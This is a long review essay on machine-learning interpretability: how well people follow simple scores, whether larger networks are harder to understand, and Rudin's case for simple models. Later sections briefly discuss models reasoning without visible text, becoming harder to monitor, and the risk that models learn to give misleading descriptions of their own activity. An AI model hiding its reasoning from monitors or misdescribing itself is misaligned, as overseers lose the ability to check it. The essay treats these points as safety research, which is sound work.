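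Slack and colleagues compared different kinds of model on one scale by counting the operations a computer performs to produce an output, including comparisons and looking up values. A path through five questions of a decision tree took 17 operations, and one through ten took 32. People took longer when there were more operations, whatever the kind of model, and some spent over half an hour on a single network. Their accuracy clearly fell as the count rose for trees, but showed no clear trend for the other two kinds of model.

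Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which led the researchers to suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. This is weak evidence for such a limit, because only networks were that large and something else about them could have caused the failures.

The number is still useful as a rough guide. The hospital's weighted sum takes 20 multiplications and 20 additions, or somewhat more than 40 operations including looking up the values. The small network takes 2,440 multiplications alone, so it would be well over the limit even if that were really 1,000.

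### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Counting operations treats every step as equally hard. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that some additions to a model slowed people down much more than others. Participants were given lists of if-then rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, again so that prior knowledge wouldn't help. They had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one input would make a difference.

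Adding new concepts to the rules slowed people down the most. A hospital's rules might, for example, define "unstable" as low blood pressure with a fast heartbeat, and then use that word in later rules. Going from one such concept to five added roughly 20 seconds to an answer, or about six seconds per concept. Making the rules longer added about 10 seconds, and mentioning the same input in more rules added a few seconds at most. To the researchers' surprise, people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time.

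None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. Only 367 of the 900 people recruited remained. The experiment shows that capable people can handle ten rules when they have enough time, which a nurse caring for eight patients may not have.

Concepts invented for aliens are also unusually hard to follow. Doctors already know what "septic shock" means, so a rule that uses the term may take them very little effort to understand.

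### Seeing the workings and noticing errors

One reason to want a simple model is that its users might notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw its weights, while others saw it as a black box. The two-input and eight-input models gave the same prices for ordinary apartments, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the model was presented.

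People who saw the weights of the two-input model predicted its outputs best. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than the others did, although the model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and priced the apartment at $1.5 million, which was clearly too much. People who saw the model's weights had enough information to find the error, but they stayed closer to its price than people who couldn't see the weights. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed $1.48 million on average. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

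Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. Their last two experiments fit this explanation. Seeing the weights was no longer a disadvantage when people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, or when a message warned them that an apartment was unusual. The researchers report no advantage from seeing the weights in either case.

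In the first two experiments, the people who saw all eight weights were worse at predicting the model's output than the other three groups, including those who saw no weights. The researchers noticed this only after looking at the data, so it needs confirmation. Nurses may also be better at spotting a strange set of vital signs than online workers are at spotting a strange apartment. Still, a hospital should not assume that a transparent score, such as one with 20 visible weights, will help its staff catch errors.

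### Following a model and believing it

So far, "simpler" has meant "easier to use correctly". *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) points out that people may still not accept such a model. It calls one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. For example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days is comprehensible but implausible.

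This distinction helps explain why older studies seem to conflict. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Huysmans and others measured comprehensibility in 2011 and found that people answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently as models grew, and Piltaver and others, who also measured comprehensibility, later found a similar pattern for decision trees.

In 1993 Kononenko found that medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. The experts preferred a model that listed the evidence for and against from every measurement. In 2011 Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students which models they found easier to understand. The students favoured larger models for data about labour, which they knew something about, and smaller ones for data about contact lenses, which they didn't. Both studies recorded people's opinions of the models, which probably depended partly on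 how plausible the models seemed.

Fürnkranz and colleagues then ran their own test, collecting 1,002 judgments on pairs of rules that covered similar numbers of cases but differed in length. People tended to find the longer rule more plausible when the rules were about mushrooms or the quality of life in cities. Length made no clear difference for rules about films or traffic accidents. People did not prefer the shorter rules in any domain.

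Some of this preference came from people misreading "and". A rule that applies to mushrooms with white veils and close gills covers only those with both features, but people may think it covers mushrooms with either feature, just as "she invited friends and colleagues" can refer to two groups. When the researchers excluded people who made this mistake, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and weakened for mushrooms.

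When participants could see how often each film rule had been right and how many films it covered, they also judged the rules with higher success rates more plausible and ignored the number of films. A doctor with the same habit would trust a rule that was right for nine out of ten patients over one that was right for 850 out of 1,000, despite the much smaller sample.

When a hospital asks its doctors whether a score "makes sense", it mostly measures whether they find the score plausible. Their approval is poor evidence that they can follow it, but their answers are still useful. Doctors may ignore a score they don't believe, and they may be right to object if a short score leaves out something that matters in rare cases.

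### What the 2026 studies add

Compared with earlier work, studies from 2026 suggest that a model's size matters less and its fit with what people already know matters more.

The strongest evidence comes from *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without describing the algorithm, and asked which of two new posts it would rank higher. People predicted even algorithms built on large language models well if the algorithm followed a single concept, they knew that concept, and the algorithm applied it as they would. If any of these three conditions failed, accuracy was close to guessing, even for simple algorithms such as those that counted certain words.

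This challenges the claim that complex models are harder to follow. People can often predict what an opaque model will do without knowing how it works. The pedestrian detector probably meets all three conditions in ordinary traffic, because "there is a person in the road" is a single familiar idea and a good detector's output usually matches people's judgment. But the dangerous images are the ones where the output differs from people's judgment, and this kind of understanding fails on those images.

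For models that people read directly, the best format seems to depend on the data. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, gave 340 people either weights or a decision tree that approximated a small neural network with six inputs. Weights helped more with wine quality, where the effects of the inputs roughly add up, and trees helped more with mushrooms, where they do not. The advantage of trees in Slack and colleagues' experiment may therefore not generalize. People also did significantly worse when they had to remember a tree than when they could read it, and they again found questions about changes harder than plain predictions.

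In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) turned one loan-default equation into several simpler forms, including a points-based scorecard. The 36 respondents found the simpler forms easier, but they answered 92% to 100% of questions correctly for every form, including the equation, because they were asked only how a given condition affected the prediction. The scorecard was much worse at identifying defaults, partly because the researchers split every input at its median instead of looking for the best cut-off. Respondents did not know about this weakness when they said which form they preferred. Finance professionals mostly chose a plain if-then rule, while AI researchers mostly chose points, so it makes sense to test a score on people in the profession that will use it.

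Other recent studies measured preference or effort. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), 73 people preferred the simpler of two solutions to a combinatorial problem, though differences in complexity explained only about 8% of the variation in their choices. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) examined additive models, which give each measurement its own curve. The number of peaks and troughs in a curve predicted how much mental effort 57 people said it took to read. A hospital using such a model could therefore make it easier to read by smoothing the curves, without removing any measurements.

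### Testing the hospital score

A hospital can fairly easily reuse the designs of these experiments to test whether its own staff will follow its score, which the existing results don't show. The participants should be a sample of the nurses and doctors who will use the score.

1. Choose 16 past patients whose records played no part in training. Twelve should be ordinary patients, half of whom trigger an alert. For a few of the twelve, the score should differ from what a clinician would expect. The other four should be patients for whom the score is badly wrong, such as a healthy patient whose slipped sensor recorded a blood oxygen level of 60%.
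2. Divide the staff at random into three groups. One group sees the score and its weights, one sees the score without its weights, and one works without the score. Give the first two groups ten practice patients, so that they can learn how the score behaves.
3. For each ordinary patient, ask the first two groups whether the score will raise an alert. Then change one measurement and ask again. The change should reverse the answer half the time.
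4. Show these groups the score's actual output, and ask all three groups whether they would watch the patient more closely. Put the four unusual patients last, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did, because people trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake.
5. Record every answer and how long it took. Only at the end, ask how convincing the staff find the score, and report these ratings separately.

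The main measure of comprehension is how often a person answers both questions about a patient correctly. Someone guessing would do this 25% of the time. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that predicting outputs is only one part of understanding. The decisions about the unusual patients therefore need a separate result. The hospital should set its pass mark and time limit in advance. It might require 80% of answer pairs to be correct, with a limit of one minute per patient. It might also require staff who have the score to do no worse on the unusual patients than staff who don't.

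By the usual statistical standards, a study needs about 138 independent answers per group to detect a difference between 65% and 80% correct. If each person assesses 12 ordinary patients and their answers are only weakly correlated with one another, about 25 people per group should be enough. Each person assesses only four unusual patients, which gives far fewer answers, so a study of this size would reliably detect a difference in how often staff catch errors only if it exceeded about 20 percentage points.

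Several results could mislead the hospital.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff call the score clear but get few answer pairs right | They find it plausible but cannot follow it | Go by the answers, not the ratings |
| Nearly everyone is right, with or without the weights | The questions are too easy, or medical knowledge is enough to answer them | Add patients for whom the score and clinical judgment differ |
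| Staff predict the output but guess after a change | They can do the sum but do not know what drives it | Use fewer measurements or rounder weights |
| Answers are accurate but take several minutes | Staff are making up for the difficulty with time | Repeat the test at the pace of a real ward |
| Staff who see the weights predict better but miss more errors | The weights distract them from the patient | Ask for their own judgment first, flag unusual values and test again |

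The hospital should also count the staff who fail the practice questions, because they will use the score on the ward too. Lage and colleagues could exclude such people because they wanted to compare types of complexity.

A score that the staff cannot follow even after changes may still be accurate enough to use. But if they do not catch its errors in the test, the hospital should not count their supervision as a safeguard.

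## Whether larger neural networks are harder to understand

A nurse might learn to follow a score with 20 weights, but nobody can work through a network with a billion. Researchers instead look for parts of the network they can understand, such as a group of neurons that detects wheels, and many expect such parts to become harder to find as networks grow. The hardness proofs do not show whether this is true, because they concern the networks of each size that are hardest to explain, and a large network may compute a simple function. Only measurements on trained networks of different sizes can show whether larger ones are harder to understand in practice.

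### Neurons, features and circuits

The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that make it most active and look for what they have in common. If a neuron in the pedestrian detector were active whenever an image contained a wheel, it would be easy to label. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no single label fits them.

The leading explanation for this is superposition, which Elhage and others described in 2022 in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a pattern of activity across several neurons. Suppose that two neurons, whose activity can be positive or negative, must store three concepts:

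wheel = (1, 0), dog = (−0.5, 0.87), tree = (−0.5, −0.87).

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two neurons' activity by the concept's two numbers and adds the results. If the image contains only a wheel, this gives 1 for wheel and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts. Turning negative results into zero leaves exactly the right answer. If the image contains a wheel and a dog, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), which gives 0.5 for wheel, 0.5 for dog and −1 for tree. The layer still detects the right two concepts, but at half strength. The scheme works well when few concepts occur together. But the first neuron's activity changes with all three concepts, so anyone who studies that neuron alone will be confused.

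Researchers try to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on records of the first network's activity. It turns each pattern of activity into a much longer list of numbers and then back into the original pattern. Training penalises it for using more than a few of these numbers at a time, so each one tends to stand for a single concept. Researchers call these numbers features and label each one by examining the inputs that activate it. In 2024 Templeton and others at the AI company Anthropic found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, emotional states and unsafe behaviour in a large language model.

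It is less clear that the network itself uses these features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes two worrying results by Korznikov and others. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features in the same network, and random autoencoders do as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests.

To find circuits, researchers switch off parts of the network and see which ones a task depends on.

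### Why size could matter either way

A larger network has more parts, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. A network with 144 parts has 10,296 pairs that might interact, and one with 1,024 parts has 523,776. Larger networks may also store more concepts together and contain more backup parts that take over when a researcher switches another part off.

Larger networks may also be easier to understand in some ways. A network with more neurons has less need to store several concepts in each one, and a more accurate network may learn concepts closer to our own. For example, a weak pedestrian detector might rely on vertical edges above grey asphalt, while a better one might have something like the concept of a person.

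Chris Olah, one of the founders of interpretability research, conjectured that as models become more capable, they first become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again. Evan Hubinger reported the conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). In Olah's account, the simplest models are easy to understand. Somewhat better ones learn confused concepts because they don't have the capacity to express clearer ones. Models closer to human ability learn clear concepts that people recognise, and models far beyond it learn concepts that people lack.

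Olah's curve, like DARPA's chart of accuracy against explainability, did not come from measurements. The curve's horizontal axis is capability, which depends on training data and methods as well as size.

### Early tests on single neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) ran the first large test of this kind in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to guess how active each neuron would be on each word of new text. A score of 1 meant the guesses matched the real activity perfectly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

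Using one model to explain another model's neurons worked worse when the explained model was larger, possibly because the later layers of larger models were harder to explain. Size was not the only factor, since scores also rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations and when the researchers changed the function that the explained model's neurons apply to their inputs.

*Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people could predict what activates a neuron or similar unit in an image model. Participants saw images that strongly activated the unit, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. They gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand. None of the newer models was easier to understand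 than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the most recent ones seemed harder.

Both tests treat the single neuron as the unit to explain. If superposition is common, that is the wrong unit, and poor scores may reflect this choice more than the network. Researchers have since mostly moved on to features and whole patterns of activity. For language models, the result about neurons is now also in doubt. According to Madsen and colleagues, Dravid and others found in 2026 that certain neurons that recur across models become more selective as the models grow. The Zimmermann study is still relevant to anyone assessing a pedestrian detector, because nearly all the later work on size concerns language models.

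### Circuits in two families of models

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, tested whether circuits spread out as language models grow. The study concerns attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. Each head uses three sets of weights to compute what it looks for (queries), what it compares that with (keys) and what it passes on (values). Every head has its own keys and values in the Pythia models, while groups of heads share them in the Qwen2.5 models, a design called grouped query attention that saves memory.

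Venkatesh tested three models from each family on three tasks. The first was to complete a sentence that introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off just before naming the person John gives something to. The right answer is Mary. The second was to continue a repeated sequence of random words. The third was to recall facts such as the capital of France. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to switch off, starting with the most important, to reduce a model's performance by 80%.

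| Model | Parameters | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The paper gives both numbers for the smallest Qwen2.5 model on facts. The fact column covers only facts that every model in the family recalled, 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5.)

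Model size is a poor predictor of how many attention heads a circuit uses. In Pythia, the circuit for repeated sequences grew slightly with model size, while the circuit for names shrank and then grew by one head. For facts, whether the number rises or falls with size depends on how one counts. When Venkatesh tested each Pythia model on all the facts it could recall, including harder ones, the number of heads fell from 135 to 36 to 4 as the models grew. The 135 heads are nearly all of the smallest model's 144. In the largest model, which has 1,024 heads, 93 is about 9%.

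The case that attention design explains the difference between the families is weaker than the title suggests. Switching off one shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it, and in the largest Qwen2.5 model seven heads share each set. Counting all the affected heads would give up to 7 for names, 42 for repeated sequences and 7 for facts, compared with 3, 28 and 93 for the largest Pythia model. Qwen2.5 would then keep its advantage only on facts.

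The single bottleneck in the larger Qwen2.5 models also may not be a circuit for facts. It is in the first layer, as is the most important head for names. If two unrelated tasks both fail when a researcher disrupts the first layer, that layer may do something every task needs. Venkatesh found that disrupting other layers did no such damage, which rules out that any disruption would have the same effect. A better control would be to disrupt the first layer and test the model on many unrelated tasks.

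As Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families also differ in training data and methods, so isolating the effect of attention would require training otherwise identical models with and without sharing. Pythia's most important heads changed between easy and hard facts, while Qwen2.5's stayed the same. This is the most useful finding for safety, because a warning system that monitors particular heads is of little use if the model relies on different heads for difficult inputs.

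### Models that describe their own activity

Another approach is to have the language model describe its own internal activity. Researchers record the list of numbers that a layer produces for one word. They then write a new prompt that asks what a word means, and substitute the recorded numbers for that word. If the model treats the numbers as a word, it may describe the concept they encode. Without further training, this rarely works, and the model often fluently describes the wrong thing.

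Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues made the method much more reliable by training a small adapter that adjusts the numbers before insertion (*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, 2026). The simplest version multiplies all the numbers by one constant and adds a fixed list of numbers, which takes 4,097 parameters for a model with 8 billion. They trained the adapters on labelled patterns of activity and left the language model unchanged. For prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by a Wikipedia topic, the best adapter's descriptions identified the right topic among tens of thousands 94% of the time, compared with about 1% without an adapter.

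The researchers tested four Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models write better descriptions of almost anything, so better descriptions of internal activity would prove little by themselves. For comparison, the researchers had each model write ordinary descriptions of the same topics without naming them, as in the game Taboo. Performance on this task levelled off at an intermediate size. Descriptions of internal activity were less accurate at every size, but they kept improving up to 72 billion parameters, which narrowed the gap.

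A second comparison supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave a language model a description of an autoencoder feature, had it write matching text and checked whether the text activated the feature. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the adapter's descriptions succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 56% for the original labels and their paraphrases. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 70% and 60%. The two models had different autoencoders, so size may not be the only reason for the adapter's larger advantage in the bigger model.

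This is the best evidence that larger models can be easier to understand in at least one respect. It arises because the model is, unusually, also the tool used to read it, so the tool improves as the model does. A pedestrian detector that produces no language cannot benefit this way, at least not directly.

The method is also better at confirming a suspicion than at finding something unexpected. Given "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", a model answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. The researchers generated ten descriptions for every word at every layer, for 500 questions of this kind. At least one description named the unstated intermediate answer for 91% of the questions, compared with 56% without the adapter. But even on questions where both methods succeeded, only about 4% of the adapter's descriptions named it. Someone who was not already looking for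 Plato would have to pick him out from many other descriptions.

A correct description explains what one pattern of activity represents, but not how the network computed it or what the network did next. Pepper and colleagues warn that accurate labels for some features do not guarantee that every feature that matters for safety is covered, and that models might learn to produce misleading descriptions.

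### A language model with a concept layer

All the methods so far start with a trained network. Guide Labs, the company behind the study by Madsen and colleagues, instead trained Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, to pass its outputs through a layer of named concepts. Koh and others had introduced such layers for classifiers in 2020.

The company first built a library of concepts. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and the researchers grouped the roughly 500 million tags into over 33,000 concepts, from broad topics to tones of voice. They then trained a small model to mark which concepts appear in each of the 11 billion passages of training text. To test the library, they showed people words typical of a concept and asked how well various names fitted them. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other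 people.

Steerling's concept layer comes at the end of the network, just before the step that scores every possible next word. It replaces the network's final pattern of activity with a sum of three parts:

activity = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder.

The layer combines three parts: labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. Each concept has a fixed pattern, which the layer multiplies by a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the concept is present. The model learns the unlabelled concepts for itself, and there are about three times as many of them as labelled ones. The remainder is whatever the concepts fail to capture. Because the final step only multiplies and adds, the score for each word splits exactly into the same three parts. A user can see, for instance, how much the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" raised the score of the word "olive". In the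 finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to any one word.

To measure the effect of scale, the researchers trained small models with a concept layer, using computing power that varied by a factor of about a thousand. Some wrote one word at a time, and others, like Steerling, filled in several missing words at once. Four interpretability metrics improved with computing power in both kinds of model. The researchers also used the small models to forecast Steerling's results.

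| Metric | What it measures | Forecast | Steerling's main training complete | After training to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Errors in detecting labelled concepts | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (at most 1) | Share of a word's score that comes from concepts and not the remainder | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
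| Concept alignment (at most 5) | Match between a concept's name and the words it promotes | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Developers can use more computing power to train a larger model or to train on more text. With the same computing power, larger models did better on the first two metrics, while models trained on more text did better on alignment. So part of the improvement comes from size.

However, all the models used the same concept library, which took up about 89% of the parameters in a model of 10 million but only 4% in Steerling. Madsen and colleagues recognise that this made the smallest models worse at predicting text. It could also have lowered their interpretability scores, in which case some of the apparent benefit of scale comes from the library taking up a smaller share of the parameters.

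The forecasts were close for three metrics. Steerling's independence loss was better than the forecast based on computing power, but much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a more detailed forecast based on the model's size and amount of training text. Training it to follow instructions then made the loss worse than both forecasts. The researchers had also changed the training method partway through, partly to improve these metrics, so Steerling's results don't isolate the effect of scale.

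### What the four metrics leave out

Guide Labs built the model, offers it through its own product and chose the metrics. It also trained the model directly to do well on the first three. Better scores on those three show that this training works better at larger scale, but people might not understand the model any better.

Concept contribution is the metric most likely to mislead, because it counts unlabelled concepts as well as labelled ones. If labelled concepts add 1 point to a word's score, unlabelled ones add 8 and the remainder adds 1, the concept contribution is 0.9, even though a user would know the names of the concepts behind only a tenth of the score.

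Concept loss is also hard to judge because it averages over all 33,000 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If a typical passage contains ten of them, a layer that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, ten in 33,000, would have a loss of about 0.003. Steerling's loss of 0.002 is only somewhat better than that, even though it is close to zero.

Good scores on the metrics also did not guarantee that users could control the model through its concepts. A user should be able to make the model write about a concept by strengthening its pattern. Towards the end of the first stage of training, three of the four metrics had changed only modestly, but about a third of the concepts the researchers tried to strengthen never became active, however strongly they intervened. The researchers fixed much of this problem by adding examples of such interventions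 to the training.

The largest omission is the rest of the network, which contains about 96% of the parameters. Most of these help to produce the final pattern of activity, and the concept layer shows only which concepts led from that pattern to a word. If Steerling were given a patient's notes and output "low risk", the layer might show that the concept "stable condition" was responsible, but not how the network arrived at that concept from the notes. Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the whole model is understandable. Their human study tested the names of concepts, and they report no test of whether users could predict Steerling's outputs or notice its mistakes.

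### What the concept layer costs

Adding a concept layer to the small models made their text prediction slightly worse, and this effect did not grow with computing power. The researchers conclude that making a model interpretable reduces its performance by a small amount that does not increase with scale.

Steerling itself was compared with other developers' models, not with an otherwise identical model that lacks the layer. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 11% below the 57.8% average of six models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about 26% below the 45.4% average of five similar models. The other developers used different data and training methods, so nobody can tell how much of either gap is due to the layer. All of these models are far weaker than the best ones of 2026.

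A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence of a trade-off. The researchers tried removing the remainder so that every word's score would come entirely from concepts, but this reduced performance so much that they kept the remainder. Their results suggest that each output can be partly explained with little loss of performance, but that fully explaining even this last step reduces performance too much.

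### Retreat from complete explanation

Other leading researchers have become less ambitious about explaining ordinary networks. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, announced a shift to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the earlier aim was to break models down into components and describe how these work together, whereas some of the new research describes models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in a post titled *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

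These decisions suggest that complete explanation is still far off, since the people who made them have strong reasons to want it and access to some of the largest models. But this evidence is indirect, and it is even weaker evidence that larger models are harder to understand. Lindsey gives urgent practical reasons for the change, such as the need to investigate harmful actions by current models, and these would apply even if size made no difference.

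Methods that partly explain a model continue to improve. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of a tool that lists the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The tool estimates how small changes in a layer would affect the model's later output. The new version discards groups of examples that make this estimate noisy, and in early tests it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

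### Reasoning that models do not write down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides a source of explanation that a pedestrian detector lacks. The text may not be faithful, since a model can write a plausible argument that differs from how it reached its answer. But models have often depended on the text to solve hard problems, because a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it produces the next word. Writing down intermediate results lets it continue the computation.

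More capable models have less need to write out their reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning. Lindsey describes the same change in a recent Anthropic model, and adds that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey sees this trend as a reason to develop tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

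This is a clear case of an explanation getting worse as models improve. But the studies compare more and less capable models, and better data or training can make a model more capable without making it larger.

### Which measures get worse

| Measure | As networks grow | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Possible interactions between parts | Worse | Many of them may not matter |
| Explanations of single neurons | Worse in early tests on language models; no improvement in image models | Single neurons are probably the wrong unit |
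| Number of heads in a circuit | No consistent trend; differs greatly between model families | The families differ in more than attention design |
| Models' descriptions of their own activity | Better | They cover content, not computation |
| Guide Labs' four metrics | Better, if the model has a concept layer | The developer chose the metrics and trained for three of them |
| Written reasoning | Worse as capability increases | The studies do not isolate size |

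A single curve, such as Olah's, cannot describe measures that move in different directions. On current evidence, particular concepts are easier to find in larger language models, but a complete account of what such a model does remains out of reach. It is unknown whether concepts are also easier to find in larger image models.

An engineer assessing a pedestrian detector may want to know whether the network represented a person in a particular image, or may need a list of everything that could make the network fail to trigger the brakes. A larger network might make the first task easier and would probably make the second harder. The number of parameters is not a good substitute for testing how well engineers can do either task. A manufacturer choosing between two detectors should have its engineers try to answer the same question about both, with the same tools, and record how often they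 are right.

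## Checking whether a simpler model is accurate enough

An organisation that struggles to explain an opaque model may not need it. For example, a hospital can build a score that its staff can understand, test it on the same patients as a neural network, and see how much accuracy the network adds.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models rather than opaque ones with post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched an opaque model on every input could replace the model, so a separate explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which patients those are.

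An opaque model might still be worth using if it were much more accurate, but Rudin calls that advantage a myth for tables of meaningful measurements, such as the hospital's. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data improved performance more. Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes decision that needed a completely opaque model.

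A well-known example in the paper shows that a long questionnaire can be unnecessary, but it is not evidence about neural networks. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information, yet three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed it by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if the company published it.

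Rudin suggests two rules that regulators could adopt. The stricter one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would make anyone who introduces an opaque model report how accurate interpretable methods were. The milder rule is easier to defend because it requires a comparison without assuming its result.

### The reply to Breiman

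Breiman claimed that accuracy generally requires complexity. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman compared complex models with the wrong simple ones. A linear model forces risk to rise or fall steadily with each measurement. Breiman's trees were built with a 1984 method that uses rules of thumb and does not search for the best overall tree. Computers can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes.

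Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, told Breiman of a counterexample in which a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman thought this was an exception, but Rudin thinks such results are the norm.

Rudin's claim covers only noisy problems, where the inputs don't fully determine the outcome. Two patients with the same 20 measurements can fare differently, so no model can predict every case. But an image does determine whether it shows a pedestrian. Rudin agrees that complex networks perform far better than simpler models on problems like this, including image recognition and language.

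### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

The argument depends on the Rashomon set, which consists of all the models that predict about equally well on the same data. Breiman took the name from a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set as

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ },

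where F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, and θ is the extra error one is willing to accept. The hospital might accept one percentage point. The argument then goes as follows.

1. When outcomes are noisy, many different models have nearly the same error, so the Rashomon set is large.
2. A large set is likely to contain whole neighbourhoods of models, each made up of a good model and all the models with almost the same outputs.
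3. Simple models are spread among the complex ones, so that every good complex model has a simple one nearby. For example, a score with whole-number points can closely follow one with long decimals.
4. A small change in a model's outputs causes only a small change in its error.
5. Each large enough neighbourhood therefore contains a simple model that is accurate enough.

Semenova and colleagues illustrate the effect of the set's size with 100,000 complex models. If 1% of them are good enough, a random sample of 526 has a more than 99% chance of including a good one. If only 0.1% are good enough, the sample must contain 5,156 models for the same chance. The researchers point out that real simple models are not a random sample, so these numbers only illustrate the idea.

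The argument fails if the Rashomon set is small or if the simple models are all far from the good ones. I think the second condition matters more than Rudin's emphasis on noise suggests. A blurred image taken at night is also noisy, yet no short rule about pixels comes close to a good pedestrian detector.

Crook and colleagues object that Rudin gives no independent reason to expect large Rashomon sets, or simple models within them, in every domain. They add, as Lipton did, that a very large decision tree is no longer easy to explain. Even when a good simple model is known to exist, it can be hard to find, because searching for the best tree is NP-hard. These objections defeat the claim that a good simple model always exists, but a hospital still has good reason to look for one.

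Developers can check with little effort whether the search for a simpler, accurate model is promising. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different algorithms, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. Similar accuracy across them suggests but does not prove that the Rashomon set, the set of models with near-best accuracy, is large and may therefore include a simpler model.

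### Models that people can read

**Sparse decision trees and rule lists.** A sparse model uses few conditions. To find one, a computer looks for the tree or list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of conditions.

When λ is 0.01, the search adds a condition only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The three rules that matched COMPAS came from an algorithm of this kind, which proved in under a minute that no other list scored better on this measure.

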